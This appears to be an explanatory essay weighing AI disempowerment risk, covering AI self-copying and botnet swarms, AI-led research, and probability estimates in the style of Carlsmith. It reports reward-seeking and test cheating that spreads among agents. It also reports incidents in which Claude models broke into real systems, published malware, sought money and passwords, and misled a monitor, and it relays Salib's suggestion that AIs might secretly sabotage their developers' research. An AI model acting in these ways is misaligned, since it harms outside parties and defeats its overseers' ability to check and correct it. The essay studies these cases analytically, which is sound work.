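Such a population would be hard to switch off but not very powerful. A million television boxes in groups of 15 would generate tokens only about as fast as 3,100 people think, and the model they ran would be weak. By the middle estimate, OpenAI's computers could have run 7 million digital workers in 2025. For the foreseeable future, a large and capable AI population would have to run mostly in data centres, where people can find it.

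### The warning about agent swarms

In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, a much more powerful swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By comparison, the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused over $10 billion of damage, according to Guan and colleagues.

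*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several security experts doubted the warning. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched".

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said an ordinary botnet is cheap to run once it has hijacked its devices, but an AI swarm also needs models and computing power. A company that provides a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, while attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for the computing.

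Guan and colleagues' worm partly weakens Lee's argument, because it ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so each new copy cost the attacker nothing extra. But machines that can run a good model are scarce and valuable, and their owners are likely to notice when someone else uses them, so computing power is still a constraint for an attacker who steals it.

Other experts thought a swarm could do great harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage, and could have a global impact by compromising only a few widely used software providers. His claim is easier to believe than Amodei's prediction. But people could recover even from the damage Amodei fears, as long as they still controlled the factories, the power stations and most of the data centres.

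### How much AI research AI already does

Copying increases the number of AIs without making them more intelligent. Surpassing people would require better models, which AI might develop itself. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that AI systems could soon be able to design, build and train more capable successors on their own.

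The amount of code that AI writes is one sign of progress toward AI that can improve itself. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude's share was over 90%, according to an Infobae report on Anthropic's October securities filing.

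Figures like these overstate how much of the research AI does, because people can still make the design decisions when AI writes most of the code. Engineers may also accept longer programs than they would have written themselves, in which case eight times as much code means much less than eight times as much progress.

Tests of research skills are more informative. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but they also have to choose what to study and judge whether an idea is any good, which CORE-Bench doesn't test.

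Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of the research more directly in a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development. It had its own models rate its research and development work. By their ratings, Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

AI raters might overstate AI's share of the work. But if they overstated it by the same factor in both months, the share still grew more than 25-fold in half a year, so the increase is better evidence than the 26% figure. The effect on the pace of research could be modest so far. If the other 74% of the work took as long as before and couldn't overlap with the AI's share, even an infinitely fast AI would speed up the whole by only 35%.

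In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

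These results are compatible with Anthropic's estimate. A model that does most of a task well can lead it if a supervisor catches the mistakes. The two organisations' work also differs, since Epoch AI's staff analyse trends in AI, while Anthropic's build models and can often check an improvement by running a test. But Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about models' ratings of research. That preference would also seriously handicap an AI that had to decide without human help which of its own ideas to pursue.

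AI is therefore doing a quickly growing share of the work of making better AI, but people still choose the problems and check the answers. The evidence makes it hard to argue that AI-led research is far off, though it doesn't show how long those remaining human tasks will take to automate.

### Whether AI would want a smarter successor

An AI that could build a better successor might have good reasons not to, since the successor might have different aims and be powerful enough to get rid of its maker. Peter Salib, the legal scholar who proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and sue, makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He takes the usual reasons for people to fear more capable AI and applies them to an AI that is considering building one.

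He imagines an AI whose developers reward it for making paper clips. If that AI builds a more capable successor and rewards it the same way, each will get credit only for the clips it makes itself, so the two will compete for metal and the successor will win.

Sharing a single score might not help either, because training can give an AI a goal slightly different from what the score measures. The first AI may have learned the goal of bending metal into clips. Its successor may find that casting them in moulds is faster, and learn the goal of casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but judged by the first AI's goal, it is wasting metal that could have been bent.

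Even exact copies of an AI could become rivals if each cared only about what it made itself. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards an AI for its own actions. If so, an AI would have less reason to copy itself, and the copies would be less united than one would expect from their identical weights.

An AI would hold back from improving itself only if it could recognise the danger of creating a successor with different aims and did not yet know how to align that successor with its own. Salib expects AI to learn to recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can solve alignment. Part of his evidence is that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, very few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while when AI reaches roughly human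 ability, at least if AI systems have any influence over it.

So far, AI systems seem to have little influence over whether they are improved. Claude already leads part of the research at a company that is trying to build better versions of it, and it does so because people trained it to do useful work. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human ability themselves. He adds in a footnote that they could do this by running millions of human-level instances that work together, much like the population in step 4 of the second species argument.

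Refusing might also do an AI little good if people would build the successor anyway. Let q be the probability that they would. Let P be how much the AI would like a successor built by people, and N how much it would like a world with no successor. Then

value of refusing = q × P + (1 − q) × N

If rival companies make q close to 1, refusing is worth about P. The AI would then do better by helping if it could make the successor even slightly more to its liking than people would. This could be worse for people than a refusal, because the AI would have a reason to secretly pass on its own aims.

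Salib answers that AI systems might stop people from building the successor, for example by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He suggests this could save humanity from superintelligence. But if AI systems were secretly sabotaging their developers' research, people would already have lost some control over AI.

Salib's argument also applies only to AI that has its own aims and acts on them, as step 5 supposes. An obedient AI would have no reason to refuse to improve itself. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a slower rise from human-level AI to superintelligence in some cases where AI is misaligned, but a weak reason to lower an estimate of the risk of disempowerment. Salib warns that AI could cause a catastrophe without improving itself.

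### Whether improvement would speed up

Even if AI did all the research willingly, its abilities might not improve faster and faster. Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that one slow step can hold up a whole process. A better AI does research faster, but it also faces harder problems because earlier systems have already solved the easy ones.

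A simple model shows when progress would speed up. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the research it can do in a month by e, and that the next doubling takes h times as much research as the last. Then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (h ÷ e)

If each doubling also doubles research output (e = 2) but the next doubling takes three times as much research (h = 3), progress slows down. If the first doubling took 12 months, the fifth would take about five years. If the next doubling takes only one and a half times as much research (h = 1.5), progress speeds up. After the same 12-month first doubling, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven, and all later doublings, however many, would finish within four years of the start.

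That last result can't be literally true, because something else would run out first, most likely computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects the available computing power to set the pace of progress almost entirely if models can fully improve themselves. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a better idea for an experiment doesn't speed up chip production.

People who expect rapid growth can reply that five or six doublings might take AI far beyond human ability, even if progress then stopped. They can also point out that AI may find ways to use existing chips more efficiently. Nobody has measured h and e well enough to settle this, and both could change as AI takes over different kinds of research.

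Thorstad's doubts apply mainly to superintelligence. The modest version of the second species argument requires only a great many copies of a human-level system, which people can make by buying more chips.

### Making the machines

The AI systems in these experiments copied themselves only onto existing computers. Factories made the television boxes and the graphics chips in Palisade's rented machines. To reproduce without human help, AI would also need machines to do the manual work of producing such hardware.

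There is little evidence that AI can do such work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts had to get a four-legged robot to do various tasks. A team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster, than a team that had only the internet. Claude's usefulness as an adviser suggests that AI could make human workers more productive at physical jobs before it replaced them. But operating a robot bought from a manufacturer is far easier than building one, let alone making its motors and chips from raw materials.

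Better AI researchers would not remove this obstacle quickly. Salib notes that an AI might need to build a chip factory just to run faster on improved hardware, and that people would be more likely to notice so much physical activity. A secret attempt at self-sufficiency is therefore much less plausible than an open one, in which companies automate their factories to save money.

The number of people AI still needs would fall only slowly at first. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain the current AI population. If the figure is 30 million, automation would leave this many:

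| Share of the labour automated | People still needed for today's AI population | AI population that 30 million people could sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million | 20 times today's |
| 99% | 300,000 | 100 times today's |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 1,000 times today's |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 10,000 times today's |

The last column assumes that there are enough raw materials, energy and machines, but it shows that AI could become very numerous long before it became self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee forecasts that companies will automate 95 to 99% of many jobs. That would be consistent with an AI population up to 100 times larger and with millions of people still at work.

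The average also doesn't show which jobs matter most. If machines did everything in a chip factory except repair one kind of pump, production would still stop soon after the last pump mechanic left. To rule out this dependence, someone would have to run the whole supply chain for years without human workers, including repairs and replacement parts. Automating a single warehouse or assembly line is very weak evidence that this is possible.

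Workers whom AI still depends on have some power over it, because they can refuse to work. A few thousand pump mechanics might agree on a strike more easily than 30 million workers in dozens of countries, but they would also be much easier to bribe, threaten or replace. Growing automation could therefore weaken people's control well before AI could survive without them.

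## Experiments and incidents that bear on alignment failure

AI that can install copies of itself and help design its successors is dangerous only if it would use those abilities against people. Evidence on whether it would comes from how models behave in training, in experiments and, in 2026, on real companies' computers.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to rob it. It will probably end up with about ten thieves and 990 people who might catch them. Now suppose it instead runs 1,000 copies of one model, with a 1% chance that training made the model willing to rob the company. Because copies share their flaws, most likely none would be willing, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 would be. The average is ten in both cases, but a crime that needs 500 accomplices is practically impossible with the people and possible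 with the copies.

The copies would not all act on the flaw, because a copy that pays invoices has opportunities that a copy translating manuals lacks. Shared weights also help people, because catching one copy exposes the others, and the developer can withdraw or retrain the model everywhere at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) includes this possibility in a model of selection. In that model, if all the copies face the same situation and take an action that people don't reward, the whole line dies out, however many copies there were. A shared flaw is therefore most dangerous if it stays hidden until the copies are numerous and hard to replace.

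The severity of a failure also matters. In a minor failure, an AI does its task in a way nobody intended, such as writing a program that just prints the answers a test expects. In a serious failure, it harms people or ignores a clear limit to get its job done, perhaps by breaking into a stranger's server. The second species argument requires a worse failure, in which many instances seek power together for a long time and hide it from people. Minor failures are common, but they are evidence of the worst kind only if they tend to lead to it.

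### The case that AI is easy to control

In November 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published an essay, "AI is easy to control". According to a reply by Steven Byrnes, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering".

Pope and Belrose argued mainly that developers have far more access to an AI than anyone has to another person's mind. Parents can reward or punish a child, but they can't adjust the child's brain directly. Developers can read every number in a neural network, and training changes all of them in whatever direction improves the results. Pope and Belrose thought this would tend to remove any part of the network devoted to plotting against people, since a secret plot does nothing to improve the AI's score.

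They also argued that AI picks up human norms from human writing, where judgments about right and wrong are so common that a language model learns them early, before it is capable of anything dangerous.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten known failures, including deception and flattery, out of a model. The agents' best methods greatly reduced the failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The main limitation is that someone had already identified each failure and built a test for it.

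Later evidence also supports the point about human writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the text about AI that a model is trained on affects how well aligned it becomes. Adding more favourable text lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points, so developers can do this with little loss of ability. But human writing also includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, so it does not teach only good behaviour.

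Some people who worry about AI agree that today's models behave well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub would lean towards trusting what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a typical person would want, but remained very worried about future models. Other critics of Pope and Belrose were also optimistic about AI not much smarter than the smartest people. That is a significant concession, because the modest version of the second species argument is about AI of roughly human ability.

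The critics' best objection is that training rewards what developers measure, which may not be what they want. Suppose a model learns that people press a thumbs-up button when they are happy with its answers. It could come to care about making people happy or about getting the button pressed. As long as happiness and button presses go together, both aims earn the same score, so training doesn't remove the wrong one. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* adds that humanity's first scientific theories have often failed, and that a failure with AI might leave nobody to try again.

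### Learning to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tested the worry about the thumbs-up button on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers wanted or what its grader, the automated process that scored its work, would reward.

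These two motives usually produce the same behaviour, so the researchers had to separate them. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only each party's preferences and never showed an AI acting on them.

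Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did:

| Version of o3 | Told the grader rewards finishing the task | Told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

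The late version's honesty depended mostly on whether it predicted that honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report. They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behavior changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to all documents.

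The 87% figure is less alarming than it looks in one respect, because the late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents. The model was already unreliable, and the experiment showed that it could become honest if it thought its grader cared.

The result may also not generalize. It comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and o3's developers had not yet given these versions any safety training. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model, showed no such effect. That may mean Olmo's training was different. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their method working, and warned that a negative result on a new model could simply mean that the documents had not had their intended effect.

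Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is doing something the designers did not intend that earns a high reward, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A simple AI that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking without knowing that a grader exists. A model that decides not to cheat because it expects to be caught is reward-seeking, even though it behaves perfectly.

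A population of such models would behave well wherever people could check the work. This offers some protection, since whoever controlled the graders would have leverage over every copy, but less when the work is too hard to check or the copies could take over the grading. Rewards may also divide the copies, since each might want a high score for itself, as Salib argued about copies in general. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment in practice increasingly looks like a drive to do well in training and tests. It also describes ways this could lead to disempowerment, but calls that analysis "inherently speculative".

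### Why training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning works somewhat like the selective breeding that Hendrycks described, but inside a single model. The model tries many answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers like the ones that scored well. Any trait those answers share becomes more common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In a simplified case where answers either have a trait or lack it, and spread in proportion to their reward, it becomes

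change in share = p × (1 − p) × (a − b) ÷ average reward

Here p is the share of answers with the trait, and a and b are the average rewards with and without it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50%. The share rises to 11.8% after one round and to about 81% after 20.

Training can strengthen a trait that doesn't help the model succeed if that trait tends to appear alongside one that does. For example, if answers with careful checking also tend to sound arrogant, rewarding careful work will make the model more arrogant. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely matched how traits changed in the language models they trained. A model could therefore acquire a bad trait that no developer meant to reward, which weakens the argument that training removes traits that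 don't help.

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a broader framework for measuring these pressures, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It aims to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. Varied training may be one such pressure. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model gets 1,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can earn a reward every time. If training covers 100 kinds of task with ten attempts each, the trick can earn a reward at most ten times, while working out what the grader rewards can earn one in all 1,000 attempts. In the post's toy model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at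 first.

If real models behave the same way, this is a problem, because developers need varied training to produce AI that can do a wide range of economically useful work. But doing what the user wants is also a strategy that works on every task, and reward-seeking outscores it only where the grader rewards the wrong thing, so better graders should reduce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* acknowledges that it is far from certain that models with such motives will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey.

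Developers may also be able to predict some of these changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 318 training runs in which the frequency of a behaviour could change greatly. A formula from population genetics predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, with a correlation of 0.79 between forecast and result. Pope and Belrose's optimism looks more reasonable if developers can predict the effects of training as well as correct them afterwards. However, developers can predict changes only in behaviour they have thought to measure.

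### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

Developers usually test one instance of a model at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a group. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write special code for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

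Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. The agents may have learned a method as well as a norm, since the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test.

Vaid planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

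These agents had no plan and were not seeking power, so each case is a minor failure. They are relevant because the same weights behaved very differently among other agents. A developer who tested one instance and found a 7% rate of cheating might expect about 70 cheats from 1,000 copies, but could get more than 900 once the system had accepted one cheat. If worse behaviour spread in the same way, a population of copies could become dangerous even though each copy had passed its tests alone.

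Other results are more encouraging. When nobody had accepted the cheat, one honest agent's warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. After the system had accepted it, 82% cheated despite a warning. Honest AI systems may therefore help prevent cheating if they speak up early. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so using a mixture of models could slow the spread of cheating. But Vaid notes that in another study an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model is honest may depend on the task.

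The experiments used one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents also received mixed messages. When their instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without seeing another agent do it. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. The experiments show that cheating can spread under the right conditions, but nobody knows how common those conditions are in ordinary work.

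### Break-ins during tests

The most serious failures so far happened by accident. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked the model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access.

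In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. Registering required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number before it found a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, probably all of them belonging to security companies that scan new software. One exposed a password, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

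Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it then broke into someone else's machine.

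In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but the evidence did not support this. Researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to other instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

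The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 noted more often that it might do harm, but carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% when three more steps followed.

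This is a real example of instrumental convergence, since the model tried to get money, accounts and passwords without being told to. But it did so to complete one task, not to gain control over people. Under Thorstad's distinction, the incident supports the claim that AI may seek some power as a means to an end, but not the claim that it would seek enough to disempower humanity.

Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence, no coordination between instances and no goals beyond the assigned task. That is good evidence that these were serious failures and not the beginning of something worse. But Mythos 5 was not fully open about possible harm. When researchers interrupted it to ask, it admitted possible harm about 27% of the time if they told it the answer was private, and 13% otherwise. Its written reasoning also misled one of the company's automatic monitors, which flagged only about 1%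 of the model's actions when given the reasoning, but about half when given only the actions and their results.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that recent incidents come from models with secret long-term plans. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he describes current models as mostly reward-seeking. He adds that a model with a long-term aim could look exactly like one only trying to beat a test.

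### Whether developers are fixing the problem

Newer models did better in simulated versions of these tests. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, most of Anthropic's older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the two newer models averaged below 2. The newer models took harmful actions only after concluding, correctly in these tests, that they were in a simulation.

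Mythos 5 probably did badly because it had not practised on tasks that were impossible for a good reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to stop. The company had also trained a version with this practice, but employees found the version without it much more usable, so the company released that one despite its slightly worse results on alignment tests. The company now considers this a mistake. A later experiment restarted from the middle of Mythos 5's training and added more of these tasks, which lowered the average bias score to 2.8, from 4.1 for the released model.

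Pope and Belrose could fairly call this a success, since developers found a flaw, traced part of its cause and showed that training could reduce it. But it also resembles Hendrycks's story, in which companies choose the version that customers prefer, and the tests before release had not shown Anthropic how severe the problem was. Developers can't yet understand most of what is in a network, even though they can read all of it. Anthropic had access to every number in the model, but when it searched them for hidden signs of doubt about the model's claims, it found only weak hints, which it called inconclusive.

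There is also some evidence that minor failures can lead to serious ones. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of another 2026 incident, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and tested whether its models would carry out the attack. None of its eight released models did, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The attack was still a way to finish the assigned task, so the experiment links reward hacking to a more serious failure, but not to a coordinated attempt to take power.

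### What the absence of worse cases can show

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of unexpected internet access and found no other incidents as serious as these four. If the transcripts were independent trials, finding nothing worse in so many would mean that a worse incident is extremely unlikely, which could support a low or even near-zero risk estimate.

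They are not independent, because copies of one model share its flaws. For the question of whether training produces power-seeking AI, each newly trained model is closer to a single trial, however many transcripts it leaves behind. If none of n models has a flaw, the rate at which training produces it could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For 12 models, this limit is about 22%. Getting it below 1% would take about 300 models, and below 0.1% about 3,000. These figures assume that researchers would notice the flaw, and a search for internet access could easily miss a model that was waiting for a better opportunity. A person can still hold a much lower estimate, but they would have to base it on an understanding of how training works rather than on the number of uneventful transcripts.

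Better tests before release could also help, but Anthropic thinks no one yet knows how to build tests that reliably reveal every failure. It expects the problem to get harder as models improve, because they may recognise a test and behave better during it, or find ways around the monitors. The company also signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to its transcripts and staff so that METR can investigate the four incidents independently. METR may find things that Anthropic's own researchers missed.

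Even a clean record for today's models would give little support to a low risk estimate for human-level AI, since today's models may be safe partly because they can't do enough damage. The first step of the second species argument assumes that AI has become as capable as people across the economy, so limited ability would no longer offer the same protection. A low estimate would then have to depend on the AI's aims, on people's ability to detect bad ones, or on defences strong enough to hold against a large population of capable copies. As for the AI's aims, Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix the kinds of failure behind the 2026 incidents, but it regards reliably aligning extremely powerful future models as an unsolved technical problem.

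## Estimates built up from separate probabilities

People doubt the second species argument at different points. To combine those doubts into one figure, a person can multiply probabilities:

risk = P(people build capable AI) × P(alignment failure, given that they build it) × P(disempowerment, given the failure)

The chance that people build capable AI covers steps 1 to 4 of the argument. The chance of an alignment failure covers step 5, and the chance of disempowerment covers the unstated premise that the AI would win. If these probabilities are 80%, 10% and 30%, the risk is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 2.4%.

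Running the calculation backwards shows what a given total commits a person to. With the other two factors fixed at 80% and 30%, the alignment failure probability has to be:

| Total risk | Alignment failure probability it requires |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
| 2.4% | 10% |
| 1% | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.42% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% |

A total of 0.01% therefore means about one expected dangerous failure in 2,400 attempts to build such AI. Several fairly small factors can lower the total as much as one tiny factor. Three factors of 10% multiply to 0.1%, and three of 4.6% multiply to 0.01%. But someone who is sure that capable AI is coming has only two factors left, and each would have to be about 3% to reach 0.1%, or 1% to reach 0.01%.

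"Alignment failure" has to mean the same thing throughout the calculation. Minor failures are almost certain but rarely dangerous, while lasting attempts to take power are much less likely and far more dangerous. An estimate that uses either definition consistently can come to 2.4%. Combining a 95% chance of minor failures with the 30% that applies to attempts to take power would give a meaningless total of 23%.

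The formula also leaves out AI that starts with good aims and goes wrong later. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add this possibility:

risk = p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its aims are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good aims later resists correction. To illustrate a total of 0.01%, they set p₁ to 50% and the others to 1% each. Leaving out p₄ would halve the total.

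They count a takeover by a well-meaning AI as a good outcome. But they also expect that people would never regain control of their future after any takeover, which is disempowerment even if the AI rules kindly. In the same example, the chance of disempowerment is 50% × 1%, or 0.5%. A person can therefore put the chance of doom near zero and the chance of disempowerment higher, though still low.

### Carlsmith's six premises

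The best-known calculation of this kind is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI that can make plans, understands what power would let it do, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
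2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

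These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, so the original figures are now mainly useful for showing his reasoning. He was unsure of them even when he made them. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

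The 40% for premise 3 reflects two opposing expectations. He thought it would be very hard to build AI that would never seek power in any situation. But developers need only make it safe in the situations it will actually meet, and strong training against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that. For premise 5, he stressed that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the loss of everything.

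In 2021, more than a third of the probability he gave to avoiding catastrophe came from his doubt that anyone would be able to build such AI in time or want to. For someone who accepts premises 1 and 2, his other four probabilities multiply to a risk of about 10%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked people to review the report and give their own estimates. They included the philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Wallace, Ben Levinstein and David Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the AI researcher Neel Nanda and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, also took part. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

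| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
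| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Two anonymous reviewers gave 2% and less than 0.001%.

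The low estimates have different causes, so they support each other less than they seem to. Wallace's 2% comes almost entirely from his 10% for premise 1. If people could build such AI and had strong reasons to, his figures imply a 21% chance of disempowerment, twice Carlsmith's. Doubts about timing are also less plausible now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. If Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel had each given premise 1 a probability of 95%, their totals would be about 16%, 2% and 1.3%, respectively.

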